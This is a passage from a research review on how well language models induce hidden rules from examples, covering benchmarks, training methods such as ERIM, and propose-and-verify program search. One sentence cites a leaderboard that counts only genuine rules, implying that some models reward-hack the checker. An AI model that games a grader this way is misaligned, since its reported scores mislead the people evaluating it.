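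The combination of a rule and step-by-step reasoning did best in all six categories. Its lead over step-by-step reasoning alone ranges from 4 points on spatial tasks to 17 on language tasks. This is a better estimate of what the rule contributes than the comparison with direct prediction, but it probably flatters the rule too. The 8B model wrote the rules while the 4B model answered the questions, so part of the gain may simply be help from a larger model. (Other pairings of proposer and executor gave different results.)

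The scores in the direct-prediction column are hard to believe. Three are below 1%, though random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right. StrategyBench also measures consistency, the share of the three attempts at a question that give the most common answer. Direct prediction scored between 34.7% and 35.6% in these three categories, close to the minimum of 33.3%, which occurs when all three answers differ. Random guessing among four options would score about 56%. So the outputs can't mostly have been short labels, right or wrong. More likely, the model often wrote longer text that couldn't be matched exactly to an answer, and a 256-token limit may have cut some of it off. Some tasks in these categories may not be multiple choice, but formatting probably accounts for much of the apparent advantage of rules.

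Wang and colleagues, a larger group that includes all of StrategyBench's creators, got much higher direct scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult tasks, Qwen3-4B answered 35.6% correctly by direct prediction, compared with 11.6% in the StrategyBench paper. The two selections of tasks may not be identical, but that is a big difference for the same model. With the higher baseline, the advantage of stating a rule disappears:

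| Model | BIG-Bench Hard: direct | BIG-Bench Hard: rule | Other BIG-Bench tasks: direct | Other BIG-Bench tasks: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.4 | 91.7 | 84.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 63.0 |

A third group of BIG-Bench tasks shows the same pattern, as does a fifth model, Gemma 3 4B. Direct prediction does better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer the strongest models, but they are far stronger than any in the StrategyBench experiments, so the losses aren't limited to small models. The executor doesn't see the examples, so performance can drop further when a model can already solve most of the items from them.

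Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets in which an exact, statable rule connects inputs to outputs, including grid puzzles, number lists and translation into invented languages. On average, direct prediction beat step-by-step reasoning by 5.1 percentage points. On the two datasets where they could vary the number of examples, the gap grew as that number rose from 3 to 15.

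Whatever its quality, reasoning before the answer can lower accuracy partly because it puts text between the examples and the answer, which seems to make the examples harder to use. When Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets at that point, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Whether reasoning helps overall therefore depends on the task. Many BIG-Bench questions take several steps to answer even for someone who knows the method, so the benefit of step-by-step reasoning can outweigh this effect. In Zheng and colleagues' datasets, the difficulty lies more in spotting the pattern.

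### How many tasks a rule helps, and how many examples it takes

Tan and colleagues also collected rules that were more accurate than direct prediction on unseen questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the candidate rules, using two prompts for each of the six categories. The resulting collection has 11,993 rules for 241 subtasks in 22 tasks. A stricter set, limited to statistically significant gains, has 7,801 rules for 21 tasks.

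The rules all come from the training portion of the benchmark, so the count doesn't show that rules help on half of the 44 tasks. Tan and colleagues held other tasks back for testing, and the count doesn't cover those. The count is also generous, because it includes any task where at least one rule for one subtask beat direct prediction. If formatting problems lowered direct prediction's scores here as well, a rule didn't have to be very good to beat it.

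With more examples, the rules became more useful, though not steadily:

| Labelled examples | Correct answers with the rule | Outputs with a complete rule in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| 30 | 25.5% | 14.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed between 3 and 10 examples, then rose by about four points at 30. Tan and colleagues attribute the rise to more detailed rules, some of which ran past the length limit. The rise also fits the HELP and HURT experiments, where 30 examples left far fewer rival rules than five did. But the format column gives reason for caution, because most outputs lacked a complete rule in the required form at every number of examples. Tan and colleagues give no direct-prediction scores for 1, 5, 10 or 30 examples, so the extra examples might have helped direct prediction just as much.

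### Tasks that only the examples define

One of the BIG-Bench tasks, Navigate, gives a series of moves and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which the three labelled examples were:

- 2 steps north, 2 south → Yes
- 3 steps east, 3 west → Yes
- 1 step north, 1 south, 2 east, 2 west → Yes

The three examples are very weak evidence for a rule, because "always answer Yes" fits all of them. But the question already explains what to work out, so nobody who had read it would propose that rule, and the examples add little. The useful rule is a method, which is to keep track of the coordinates and check whether they end at (0, 0).

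*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that take images as well as text, divides tasks into two kinds. A Case I task is well defined without examples, like describing a photograph or answering a question about it. A Case II task is defined only by its examples. For instance, an image might show the numbers 5 and 3, and the answer could be 8, 2 or 15, depending on whether the examples use addition, subtraction or multiplication. Another Case II task gives objects invented names, which nobody could know without the examples.

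By this definition, many StrategyBench tasks are Case I. Tan and colleagues merged BIG-Bench's task instructions into the inputs, so a model could often read what to do without looking at the examples. Only one of the six categories, induction, is defined as tasks with a hidden mapping, and its direct-prediction score of 0.6% is one of the scores in doubt. StrategyBench therefore mostly measures whether a model can write a helpful method for a problem it already understands, which is not quite the same as finding a hidden rule.

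In Case I tasks, better scores with more examples don't necessarily mean the model learned how to do the task. Huang and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo, an early open model, on questions about photographs. Its accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the same dataset, but rarely rose when the examples came from a different dataset of the same kind. Some errors were correct answers in the wrong form, such as two words where the dataset expected one. Huang and colleagues suspect such models learn little from the examples except the format, much as the StrategyBench baselines suggest for text.

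Examples can also fail because they don't share a rule. In MMIQ, a collection of visual puzzles, every puzzle has its own logical rule. In *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one above) gave models the most similar other puzzles as examples. GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% with no examples and 35.7% with three, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 42.4% to 46.3%. The researchers blame the models' weak inductive ability, though they also found that similar examples didn't always help. Weak induction may be part of the problem, but if a similar-looking example follows a different rule, even a perfect reasoner couldn't induce the needed rule from it.

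A good Case II test has to make the examples necessary. *Open MI*, the test with invented names, clearly does this. All eight models in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* scored 0% on it without examples, while the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 81.5% with two. *Matching MI*, which asks a yes-or-no question about a pair of images, is less convincing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 84.0% right without any examples and only about 56% with them, so it must have inferred the rule from something other than the examples.

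The wording of a prompt can give away the rule. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) introduced TrueMICL, a set of tests meant to be unsolvable without the example images. The paper distinguishes recognising a task the model already knows from learning a new mapping. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that the instructions could still help a model recognise the task. On two of the TrueMICL tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.3% with instructions written for the task, such as a question about the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number. It scored 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the examples and answer. The same model was almost perfect when it received the examples as text or transcribed the images first. So it could read the images and find the rule in text, but it had trouble learning a rule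 directly from images.

### Training a model to state the rule

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* presents ERIM, a four-step training method based on the idea that models need to state the hidden rule to do well on Case II tasks.

1. Ordinary image questions become Case II tasks. The researchers group images that come with the same question, such as "What colour is the bus?", and replace the question with a generic instruction. They also replace most non-numerical answers with nonsense words. The missing question is now the rule. They add artificial tasks with hidden arithmetic, number sequences or conditions on which objects to count.
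2. A large model describes each image in words, and another model checks that the description includes every detail the rule depends on.
3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that reads only text, solves the tasks from the descriptions. The researchers keep its reasoning if the answer is correct and another model judges that the reasoning follows the true rule. They then remove any references to the descriptions, so that the reasoning reads as if the model had seen the images.
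4. Qwen2.5-VL-3B first trains on a mixture of plain answers, text-only versions of the tasks and the collected reasoning. Then it trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer in the right format but not for a correct rule.

The researchers tested ERIM on eight sets of Case II tasks from TrueMICL and a similar collection, VL-ICL, leaving out those that Qwen2.5-VL-3B could already do well. ERIM raised the model's average accuracy from 49.7% to 72.3%, with gains on all eight sets. On new tasks built from ShapeWorld, a dataset of simple drawn shapes not used in training, accuracy rose less, from 32.7% to 41.3%.

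To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers also trained the model on the same tasks in simpler ways:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average of 8 sets | Clock | Matching MI | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 43.6 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Plain answers only | 60.1 | 40.2 | 84.8 | 61.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.2 | 77.4 | 89.9 | 50.6 |
| ERIM | 72.3 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 64.9 |

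Reinforcement learning alone achieved about four-fifths of the full gain, without any demonstrations of how to state a correct rule. It beat ERIM on three of the eight sets, by almost 14 points on *Matching MI*. The demonstrations mattered most on the CLEVR tasks, which involve counting objects that meet a hidden condition. Reinforcement learning alone didn't help at all on those tasks. These results support explicit rules less strongly than the overall gain suggests. But the prompt for reinforcement learning asked the model to infer the rule and think before answering, so the model may well have been stating rules without having been shown how.

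Asking for a rule in the prompt did much less. When the untrained model answered directly, it averaged 59.9% on the VL-ICL tasks and 32.8% on the TrueMICL tasks. When prompted to induce the rule and then apply it, it scored 40.3% on both, which was almost 20 points lower on VL-ICL and about 8 points higher on TrueMICL. Other prompts scored lower than this on both collections: a general request to think step by step gave 20.3% and 26.6%, and examples of correct rule-finding reasoning from other tasks gave 31.7% and 30.9%.

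Shabtay and colleagues got comparable improvements without asking the model to state a rule. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 23,600 tasks with hidden rules, and the model only had to produce the final label. Its accuracy on five TrueMICL tasks rose from 59.0% to 76.2%, level with Claude Opus 5 at 76.1%. Training was less effective when the prompt also stated each task's rule. In tests with four examples, the model trained that way scored 78.9%, compared with 88.6% for the one trained with hidden rules and 66.6% for the model without either kind of training. When the prompt states the rule, the model can produce the right label without inferring the rule from the examples, so it gets less practice at inferring rules. Much of ERIM's gain may likewise come from practice on tasks with hidden rules, whether or not the model writes the rules down.

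## How the form and complexity of a rule affect its discovery

A model may fail to find a task's exact rule even when the examples are correct and sufficient to identify it. How often this happens depends on the kind of rule. Artificial tasks show this dependence best, because the researcher chooses the rule and can make it longer or more complicated.

### Rules that rewrite strings

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, used rules that rewrite strings of letters, such as "change a to b if it comes straight after b". That leaves open whether the preceding b has to be in the original string or in the rewritten one, and for the string baa it makes a difference:

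- If the rule looks at the original string, only the first a follows a b, and the result is bba.
- If it looks at the output so far, the first a becomes b, the second a then follows a b as well, and the result is bbb.

Rules of the first kind are called input strictly local (ISL), and rules of the second kind are called left output strictly local (L-OSL). A third class, right output strictly local (R-OSL), works from the right-hand end, so each letter depends on the output to its right. "Strictly local" means that only a window of k letters matters, including the letter being changed, and here k is 2.

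Hua and colleagues varied the window length k, the size of the alphabet and the number of rewriting rules that apply together. The number of ways to choose which windows trigger a change rises from six, with two letters, k = 2 and two rules, to about 2.8 million, with four letters, k = 4 and three rules.

The prompts always contained enough information to identify the rule. For two letters and k = 2, the inputs a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb are sufficient if the class and k are known. The rule above changes only ba, which becomes bb. Those six examples fit both the ISL and the L-OSL version, so the prompt also stated the class and k. For four letters and k = 4, identifying an ISL rule requires 340 examples, and the prompts in the main comparison contained twice the minimum number. Known algorithms are guaranteed to find the rules from such examples in a reasonable time.

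The models mostly didn't. The table gives the percentage of the true rules that each model found, with ten tasks per class:

| Model | ISL | L-OSL | R-OSL | Tasks where the model's rules reproduced every example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 0 of 30 |
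| o1-mini | 36.7 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 0 of 30 |
| o3-mini | 73.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 5 of 30 |

No class is clearly harder than the others, and with so few tasks a difference of ten points is only three rules. The last column is so low partly because one wrong rule can make a whole set wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini found about two thirds of the true rules, but over a third of the rules it wrote were wrong.

Widening the window, k, lowered every model's scores. Adding rules made little difference with k = 2 and two letters, but at k = 3 or 4 a second or third rule often brought the number of fully correct sets close to zero. A larger alphabet had a smaller effect. Some of the window's effect may come from prompt length, since a wider window makes the prompt much longer. Length seems to matter, because scores also fell when the prompt held more examples than necessary, which should only have made the task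 easier. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because a larger alphabet lengthens the prompt about as much (from 30 examples to 340 when the alphabet grows from two letters to four at k = 4) and lowered scores less.

All six models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones would probably do much better. Results on SLR-Bench, the set of logic puzzles about trains, give some idea of how much. According to the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which counts only genuine rules, o3-mini solved 10% of the hardest quarter of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 50% and Gemini 3 Flash 54%. GPT-4o solved 95% of the easiest quarter but only 1% of the hardest, so complex rules distinguish a model of 2024 from one of 2026 far better than the simplest rules do.

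### Formulas that are longer than they need to be

A model can also find a rule that fits every example it has seen but is far more complicated than the true rule. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) measured how often this happens and how much it harms performance.

Each task gives the model several small "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects each, and lists which objects have the properties P and Q and which pairs stand in the relations R and S. Some objects are also labelled T, and the model must write one formula that picks them out. The formula must be in first-order logic, which uses the quantifiers "every" and "some". An easy formula might be "x has R to some object that has P". A harder one, such as "every object that x has R to has S to some object that has P", puts one quantifier inside another.

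The tasks come in three settings:

- **Full observation.** The model sees all the facts, and its formula must match the labels in every world.
- **Contrastive induction.** The formula must match seven or eight YES worlds and must fail to match two or three NO worlds. Batzoglou designed the NO worlds so that tempting wrong formulas would match them exactly.
- **Existential completion.** Some facts about the relations are missing. A formula passes if the gaps in each world can be filled in some way that makes it match.

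Batzoglou measures a formula's length by the number of nodes in its syntax tree, and compares it with the length of the planted formula that produced the labels. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by a formula of any length, followed by the percentage solved by a formula at most 25 nodes longer than the planted one.

| Model | Full observation: any / within 25 | Contrastive: any / within 25 | Completion: any / within 25 |
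|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 / 19.5 | 82.5 / 73.0 | 78.0 / 59.5 |
| Grok 4 | 50.7 / 46.7 | 78.0 / 75.5 | 53.0 / 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.1 / 17.6 | 78.0 / 74.0 | 58.0 / 57.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 17.6 / 17.6 | 70.0 / 70.0 | 53.0 / 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 2.0 |

Under full observation, Grok 4 gave no usable formula for about a third of the tasks and Opus 4.6 for about a quarter, and these count as failures. In more than half of GPT-5.2's successes under full observation, its formula was much longer than the planted one.

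Nested quantifiers seem to be a large part of the difficulty. With full observation, GPT-5.2 solved all the tasks with one level of quantifier and four worlds. Batzoglou's three most difficult groups have nested quantifiers and ten worlds. GPT-5.2 solved 21% of the tasks in the easiest of these groups and none in the other two. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nesting, because more worlds also make it harder for a wrong formula to pass. The completion tasks are a better test because they always have three worlds. When the planted formula went from one level of quantifier to two, GPT-5.2's score fell from 94.2% to 53.8%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 82.5% to 21.2%.

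To test whether the long formulas were also correct, Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each full-observation task. Among GPT-5.2's formulas that fitted all the original worlds, those at most one node longer than the planted formula matched 88.7% of the new worlds, while the longer ones matched 14.7%. Hard tasks might produce both longer formulas and more mistakes, so Batzoglou also compared different models' formulas for the same task. In the 42 tasks with both short and long formulas, the short ones matched 86.0% of the new worlds and the long ones 9.9%, even after he excluded exact copies of the planted formula.

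That difference is very large, but some of the short formulas may be equivalent to the planted one, which Batzoglou didn't check. The planted formulas were also fairly short, which favours short answers. Still, one would expect this result from the Occam bound, since there are few short formulas.

Shortness helped much less in the contrastive setting, where even short formulas matched only 5% to 13% of new YES worlds, depending on the model. Many formulas, including short ones, satisfy a contrastive task, so a model can pass with a formula very different from the planted rule.

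### Rules that depend on other rules

In the logic language Prolog, one rule can use the conclusion of another. For example, one rule could derive "parent" from birth records, and another could derive "grandparent" from "parent". *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) sorts sets of such rules by how they depend on one another. In a chain, each rule feeds only one other. In a rooted graph, a rule can feed several. A disjunctive graph also allows alternative rules for the same conclusion. Each type has a recursive version, where a rule can use its own conclusion, and a final category mixes these types.

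The researchers generated 105 datasets with three levels of noise, meaning irrelevant or missing facts. Each model wrote a set of rules, a Prolog interpreter reported the mistakes, and the model tried again, for up to four attempts in total. The researchers scored the rules by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the rules accept most of the positive cases and few negative ones.

Gandarela de Souza and colleagues conclude that long chains of relations are a bigger obstacle for models than the overall complexity of the rules. Chains are the simplest structure, but no model beat Popper, an inductive logic programming system, on them at any noise level. On rooted graphs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.75 at the lowest noise level to 0.22 at the highest.

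The evidence for this is rather thin. Popper is particularly reliable on chains, so models could do worse than Popper there even if they find other structures harder. The experiment varied the structure and the noise, but apparently not the length of the chains. It also provides little evidence about recursion, because the researchers deleted any recursive rules from the models' answers before scoring them.

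### Learning a hidden machine by asking questions

The models so far had to work with the examples they were given, but a model that can choose its own might avoid the ambiguity that makes rules hard to find. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested this with deterministic finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and then accept or reject it. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only record of the letters so far. To accept exactly the strings that contain a b, a machine needs two states, one for "no b yet" and one for "b seen".

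The model could ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asked whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, it proposed a whole machine, and if the proposal was wrong, it received a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the machine that accepts any string containing a "b" in three equivalence queries. It first proposed a machine that accepts nothing and received the counterexample "bba". It then proposed one that accepts everything and received "aaa", and its third proposal was correct.

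Larger machines were much harder to find. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 15%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, all without a reasoning mode, never found a machine with four or more states. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time. Two classic algorithms, L* and TTT, solved every case. When Gemini 3.1 Pro found a machine with eight or nine states, it needed about 46% more queries than TTT.

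Dana Angluin's L* shows why the task is manageable for a program. As *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes, the algorithm keeps a table:

1. Each row stands for a string the machine has read, and each column for a possible continuation. Membership queries fill in whether the machine accepts the two together.
2. If two rows differ in any column, their strings must have led to different states. The distinct rows are therefore the known states.
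3. Once every one-letter step from a known state leads to another known state, the table describes a complete machine, and the algorithm proposes it.
4. If the proposal is wrong, the counterexample reveals something the table has missed, and the process continues.

*Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) notes that the number of queries L* makes grows only polynomially with the number of states. The number of possible machines grows far faster. With a two-letter alphabet, there are about a million ways to write down a four-state machine and about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to write down a nine-state one, though many of these are the same machine with its states renumbered. L* does not have to search through them because it builds the machine state by state.

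Menaged and colleagues also found that models failed in two ways. In some cases, the model hadn't asked enough useful questions for any of three standard algorithms to recover the machine from the answers. In others, at least one of the algorithms could recover it, but the model didn't. Every model failed in both ways, though the weaker ones mostly failed to gather enough information. Models also asked questions that earlier answers had already settled. After about 60 queries, these made up about a fifth of the queries from even the most consistent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

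The models could use only the two kinds of query. An agent that could also run code might write L* as a program, so the results are better evidence of what models can work out in text than of what an agent with tools could do.

Models that reason at length did much better here, as they did on *InductionBench*, but they don't always. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on four games with hidden rules. Most did well on the games' normal rules, but reasoning models consistently did worse than non-reasoning models on the special ones. The paper attributes this to badly chosen intermediate questions, which can send the rest of the reasoning in the wrong direction.

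### "And" rules and "or" rules

People also find some rules harder to discover than others. In a blicket-detector experiment, a machine switches on when certain objects are placed on it, and participants work out which objects matter and how. Adults tend to assume that any one of these objects is enough (an "or" rule) and often miss rules that need several objects together (an "and" rule). *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found the same bias in language models.

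In most earlier experiments with adults, the participants only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults and six models chose their own tests on a machine with four objects. An answer counted as correct only if it identified both the right objects and the right type of rule.

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
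| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek (reasoning) | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek (chat) | 4% | 46% |

Both people and models did worse on "and" rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" human participants, whom they define as those who got everything right, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. The figures for models are rough because each comes from 24 trials that cover only six different arrangements.

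Samiei and colleagues argue that "and" rules require more evidence than "or" rules. If either A or B is enough to switch on a machine, seeing it switch on with A alone shows that A matters. If the machine needs both, seeing it switch on with A and B together doesn't show whether A would have been enough.

This is true of those particular tests, but the two kinds of rule are symmetric. Testing each of the four objects alone identifies any "or" rule in four tests. Leaving out a different object each time and testing the other three identifies any "and" rule in four tests, because the machine stays off exactly when a necessary object is missing. A learner who starts with single objects will find "or" rules quickly, but with an "and" rule the machine will stay off in all four tests, leaving 11 possible combinations. Average adults started with single objects and moved only gradually to pairs,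 while the most successful ones switched quickly to larger groups. Much of the difficulty of "and" rules therefore seems to come from which combinations people and models test first.

People can also miss a rule when they have the evidence for it. Another 102 adults each watched the tests that one person in the first group had chosen. For "and" rules, only 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests.

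*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared people and models on a wider range of rules, 112 in total. Each rule defined a made-up word, such as "wudsy", for objects of different sizes, colours and shapes. For 34 rules, the label depended only on the object itself, as in "circle or blue". For the other 78, it could also depend on the other objects shown, as in "same colour as another object".

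By the last quarter of the examples, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly under the first kind of rule, compared with 93.2% for people. Under the second kind, it labelled 73.7% correctly, compared with 79.2% for people. When GPT-4 also had to state its rule, the rule it gave fitted every label for 44.1% of the first kind and none of the second. It usually described the second kind with long lists of features, such as "large circle or medium triangle or …", and rarely mentioned the other objects.

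GPT-4 stated some simple rules correctly and missed others, regardless of whether they used "and" or "or". It found "small and blue" and "circle or blue", but missed "circle and blue" and "blue or small". It also failed on all three rules of the form "one or the other but not both". A Bayesian model that searched for rules had no trouble with those three, because its built-in vocabulary included "if and only if", which makes them short. GPT-4 mostly built its rules from "and", "or" and "not", which make the same rules longer. A rule's complexity therefore depends partly on the vocabulary used to express it.

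Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model Gemma 7B on people's answers, including their mistakes. Its predictions then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new examples, a closer match than the Bayesian model achieved. When the researchers left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning, the match on those rules was about as good. But fine-tuning made almost no difference for two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea absent from the training rules. The model had apparently learned only how people combine familiar ideas.

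### Interacting parts, memory and recursion

Rules become much harder to find when their parts interact. In *InductionBench*, extra rules made the task only slightly harder as long as the windows were small. In *PBEBench* (2025), the model must find a series of string rewrites in which each step works on the output of the one before, so it can't easily check the third step until it has the first two right. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 5% of the hard problems with long series. Nested quantifiers pose a similar problem, because a model can't judge the inner part of the formula separately from the outer part.

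Models also do worse when applying a rule requires remembering more of the input. The window size in *InductionBench* and the number of states in an automaton both measure this memory, and success fell sharply as either grew. But allowing more memory also creates many more candidate rules, and neither experiment separates the two effects. The automaton results suggest that the number of candidates isn't decisive in itself, because the L* algorithm handles it easily by recording answers in an orderly table. The models did poorly at keeping track of many earlier answers in text.

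The evidence on recursion is much weaker. The Prolog study removed recursive rules before scoring. The closest comparison is between the ISL and L-OSL rules, since an L-OSL rule uses its own earlier output. Compared with the ISL rules, o3-mini found slightly fewer of the L-OSL rules and o1-mini slightly more, so there is no sign that a rule is harder to find when it uses its own output. However, L-OSL rules use only a few preceding letters, so this is little evidence about recursive programs in general.

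## Methods that propose, test and revise candidate rules

In the methods below, a language model proposes several rules, each rule is run on the examples to see whether it reproduces the labels, and the best one is revised. This gives the model more chances to find a correct rule than if it wrote only one. The L* algorithm does something similar when it corrects its automaton after each counterexample.

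### Iterative hypothesis refinement

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues described a version of this procedure that later papers still use as a baseline. Its two settings are the number of rules per round (N) and the maximum number of rounds (T).

1. The model sees the labelled examples and writes N candidate rules.
2. Each rule is turned into something a computer can run. For lists of numbers, the model translates its English rule into a Python program. For MiniSCAN, the puzzle about invented commands, it writes grammar rules that a parser can apply.
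3. The computer runs every rule on the examples. The best rule is the one that reproduces the largest share of them.
4. If the best rule reproduces them all, the procedure stops. Otherwise the model gets a list of the examples that the rule got wrong, each with the input, the correct output and the rule's output. It then writes N new rules, and the process repeats until it has run T rounds.

For the three number lists from the beginning, the best rule in the first round might be "the smallest item", which fails only on [5, 3, 8, 9]. The model then receives the rule's output, 3, and the correct answer, 5, which make "the first item" an easy correction.

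Qiu and colleagues tested this with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Besides MiniSCAN and the list puzzles (List Functions), they used ACRE, where the model works out which objects switch on a machine, and MiniARC, a set of puzzles on 5-by-5 coloured grids. The table shows task accuracy, the percentage of tasks on which the model got every test item right.

| Method | MiniSCAN | List Functions | ACRE | MiniARC |
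|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.0 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 13.8 |
| One rule, one round | 46.0 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 3.8 |
| Five rules, one round | 70.0 | 52.4 | 48.0 | 9.2 |
| One rule, up to three rounds | 95.0 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 6.9 |
| Five rules, up to three rounds | 85.0 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 |

On List Functions, writing more rules and revising them each added about ten points, and doing both added almost twenty. More attempts alone don't explain the gain, because a majority vote over five direct answers scored 38.0%, slightly below a single answer. Extra attempts help when there is a way to tell good ones from bad, and the checking method also matters. When GPT-4 had to judge its own rules without an interpreter, it scored 52.0% on List Functions and zero on MiniSCAN, partly because it was bad at applying those rules.

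MiniARC was the exception, with task accuracy barely changed from direct prediction and accuracy per item down from 33.1% to 18.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend on pattern matching, which direct prediction may do better. A model can sometimes continue a visual pattern that it can't describe precisely enough for a program. These results are for a 2023 model, but later work on larger grids found the same contrast between the two kinds of puzzle.

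### Why testing on the same examples can mislead

On MiniSCAN, writing five rules per round did worse than writing one, 85% against 95%. Qiu and colleagues think that the selection may have overfitted, meaning that it picked rules that suited the given examples but not new ones. (There is another possible reason. They sampled more randomly when asking for five rules than when asking for one.)

An example with invented numbers illustrates how selection causes this. Suppose a wrong rule gets any one example right with probability 0.7, so it reproduces all five examples with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%. If the model writes 15 such rules over three rounds, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one reproduces all five. When one does, the procedure stops and returns a rule that is wrong on 30% of new cases. This becomes more likely as the model tries more rules.

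Revision makes the problem worse because the model sees exactly which examples its rule gets wrong. It can find the true rule or add a special case to the old one for each failure, and both get a perfect score.

The remedy is to keep some labelled examples back and use them only to choose between finished rules.

### Choosing a program on held-back examples

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a method called LLM-PV, short for "propose and verify". (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the data.) For each task, they showed the model 100 of 200 labelled examples and had it write up to five Python programs. They then ran these programs on the other 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. The model was not told how its programs performed, so it did not revise them based on the held-back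 examples.

The Occam bound then has to cover only the five finished programs. If one of them gets all 100 held-back examples right, its error rate on new cases is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence.

But the bound doesn't guarantee that any of the five programs will be good. If the model writes a good program one time in ten, it needs about 35 attempts for a 97.5% chance of at least one. To have the same chance with only five attempts, it has to write a good program about half the time. Sampling from the model still compares well with blind search, since there are about 10²¹ strings of just ten ordinary keyboard characters.

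All 13 tasks had yes-or-no labels in equal numbers, so guessing scores 50%. In several, the label depended on parity, such as whether the number of 1s in ten hidden positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. In others, it depended on whether a string contained a fixed pattern, was a palindrome or had correctly nested brackets, or whether a 100-digit number was prime. The table shows how GPT-5 did on eight of the tasks, with and without tools for running code. For direct prediction, the model saw all 200 examples.

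| Task | Direct, no tools | Direct, tools | LLM-PV, no tools | LLM-PV, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the whole string | 82 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of ten hidden positions | 47 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| Contains the first fixed pattern | 55 | 51 | 78 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 79 | 91 | 50 | 100 |
| Nested brackets | 57 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Prime | 55 | 62 | 53 | 100 |
| Prime after adding 47 | 47 | 56 | 64 | 81 |
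| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 44 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks with tools but on only one without them, and without tools it did much worse than direct prediction on palindromes. So most of the success depended on GPT-5's ability to run code before it submitted a program. It could try an idea on its 100 examples, see the errors and try another. In one record of its reasoning on prime numbers, it began with simple rules about digits, moved on to remainders, and ended with a standard test for primes that matched every label. This is the same loop that Qiu and colleagues used, except that the model ran it by itself. It may have tried many more than five programs, but this doesn't weaken the bound, because none of those trials used the held-back examples.

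Being able to write and run code wasn't enough on its own either. Singhal and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in two general systems for automated machine learning, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, which could do both. These systems returned trained predictors instead of rules, and they mostly scored near chance.

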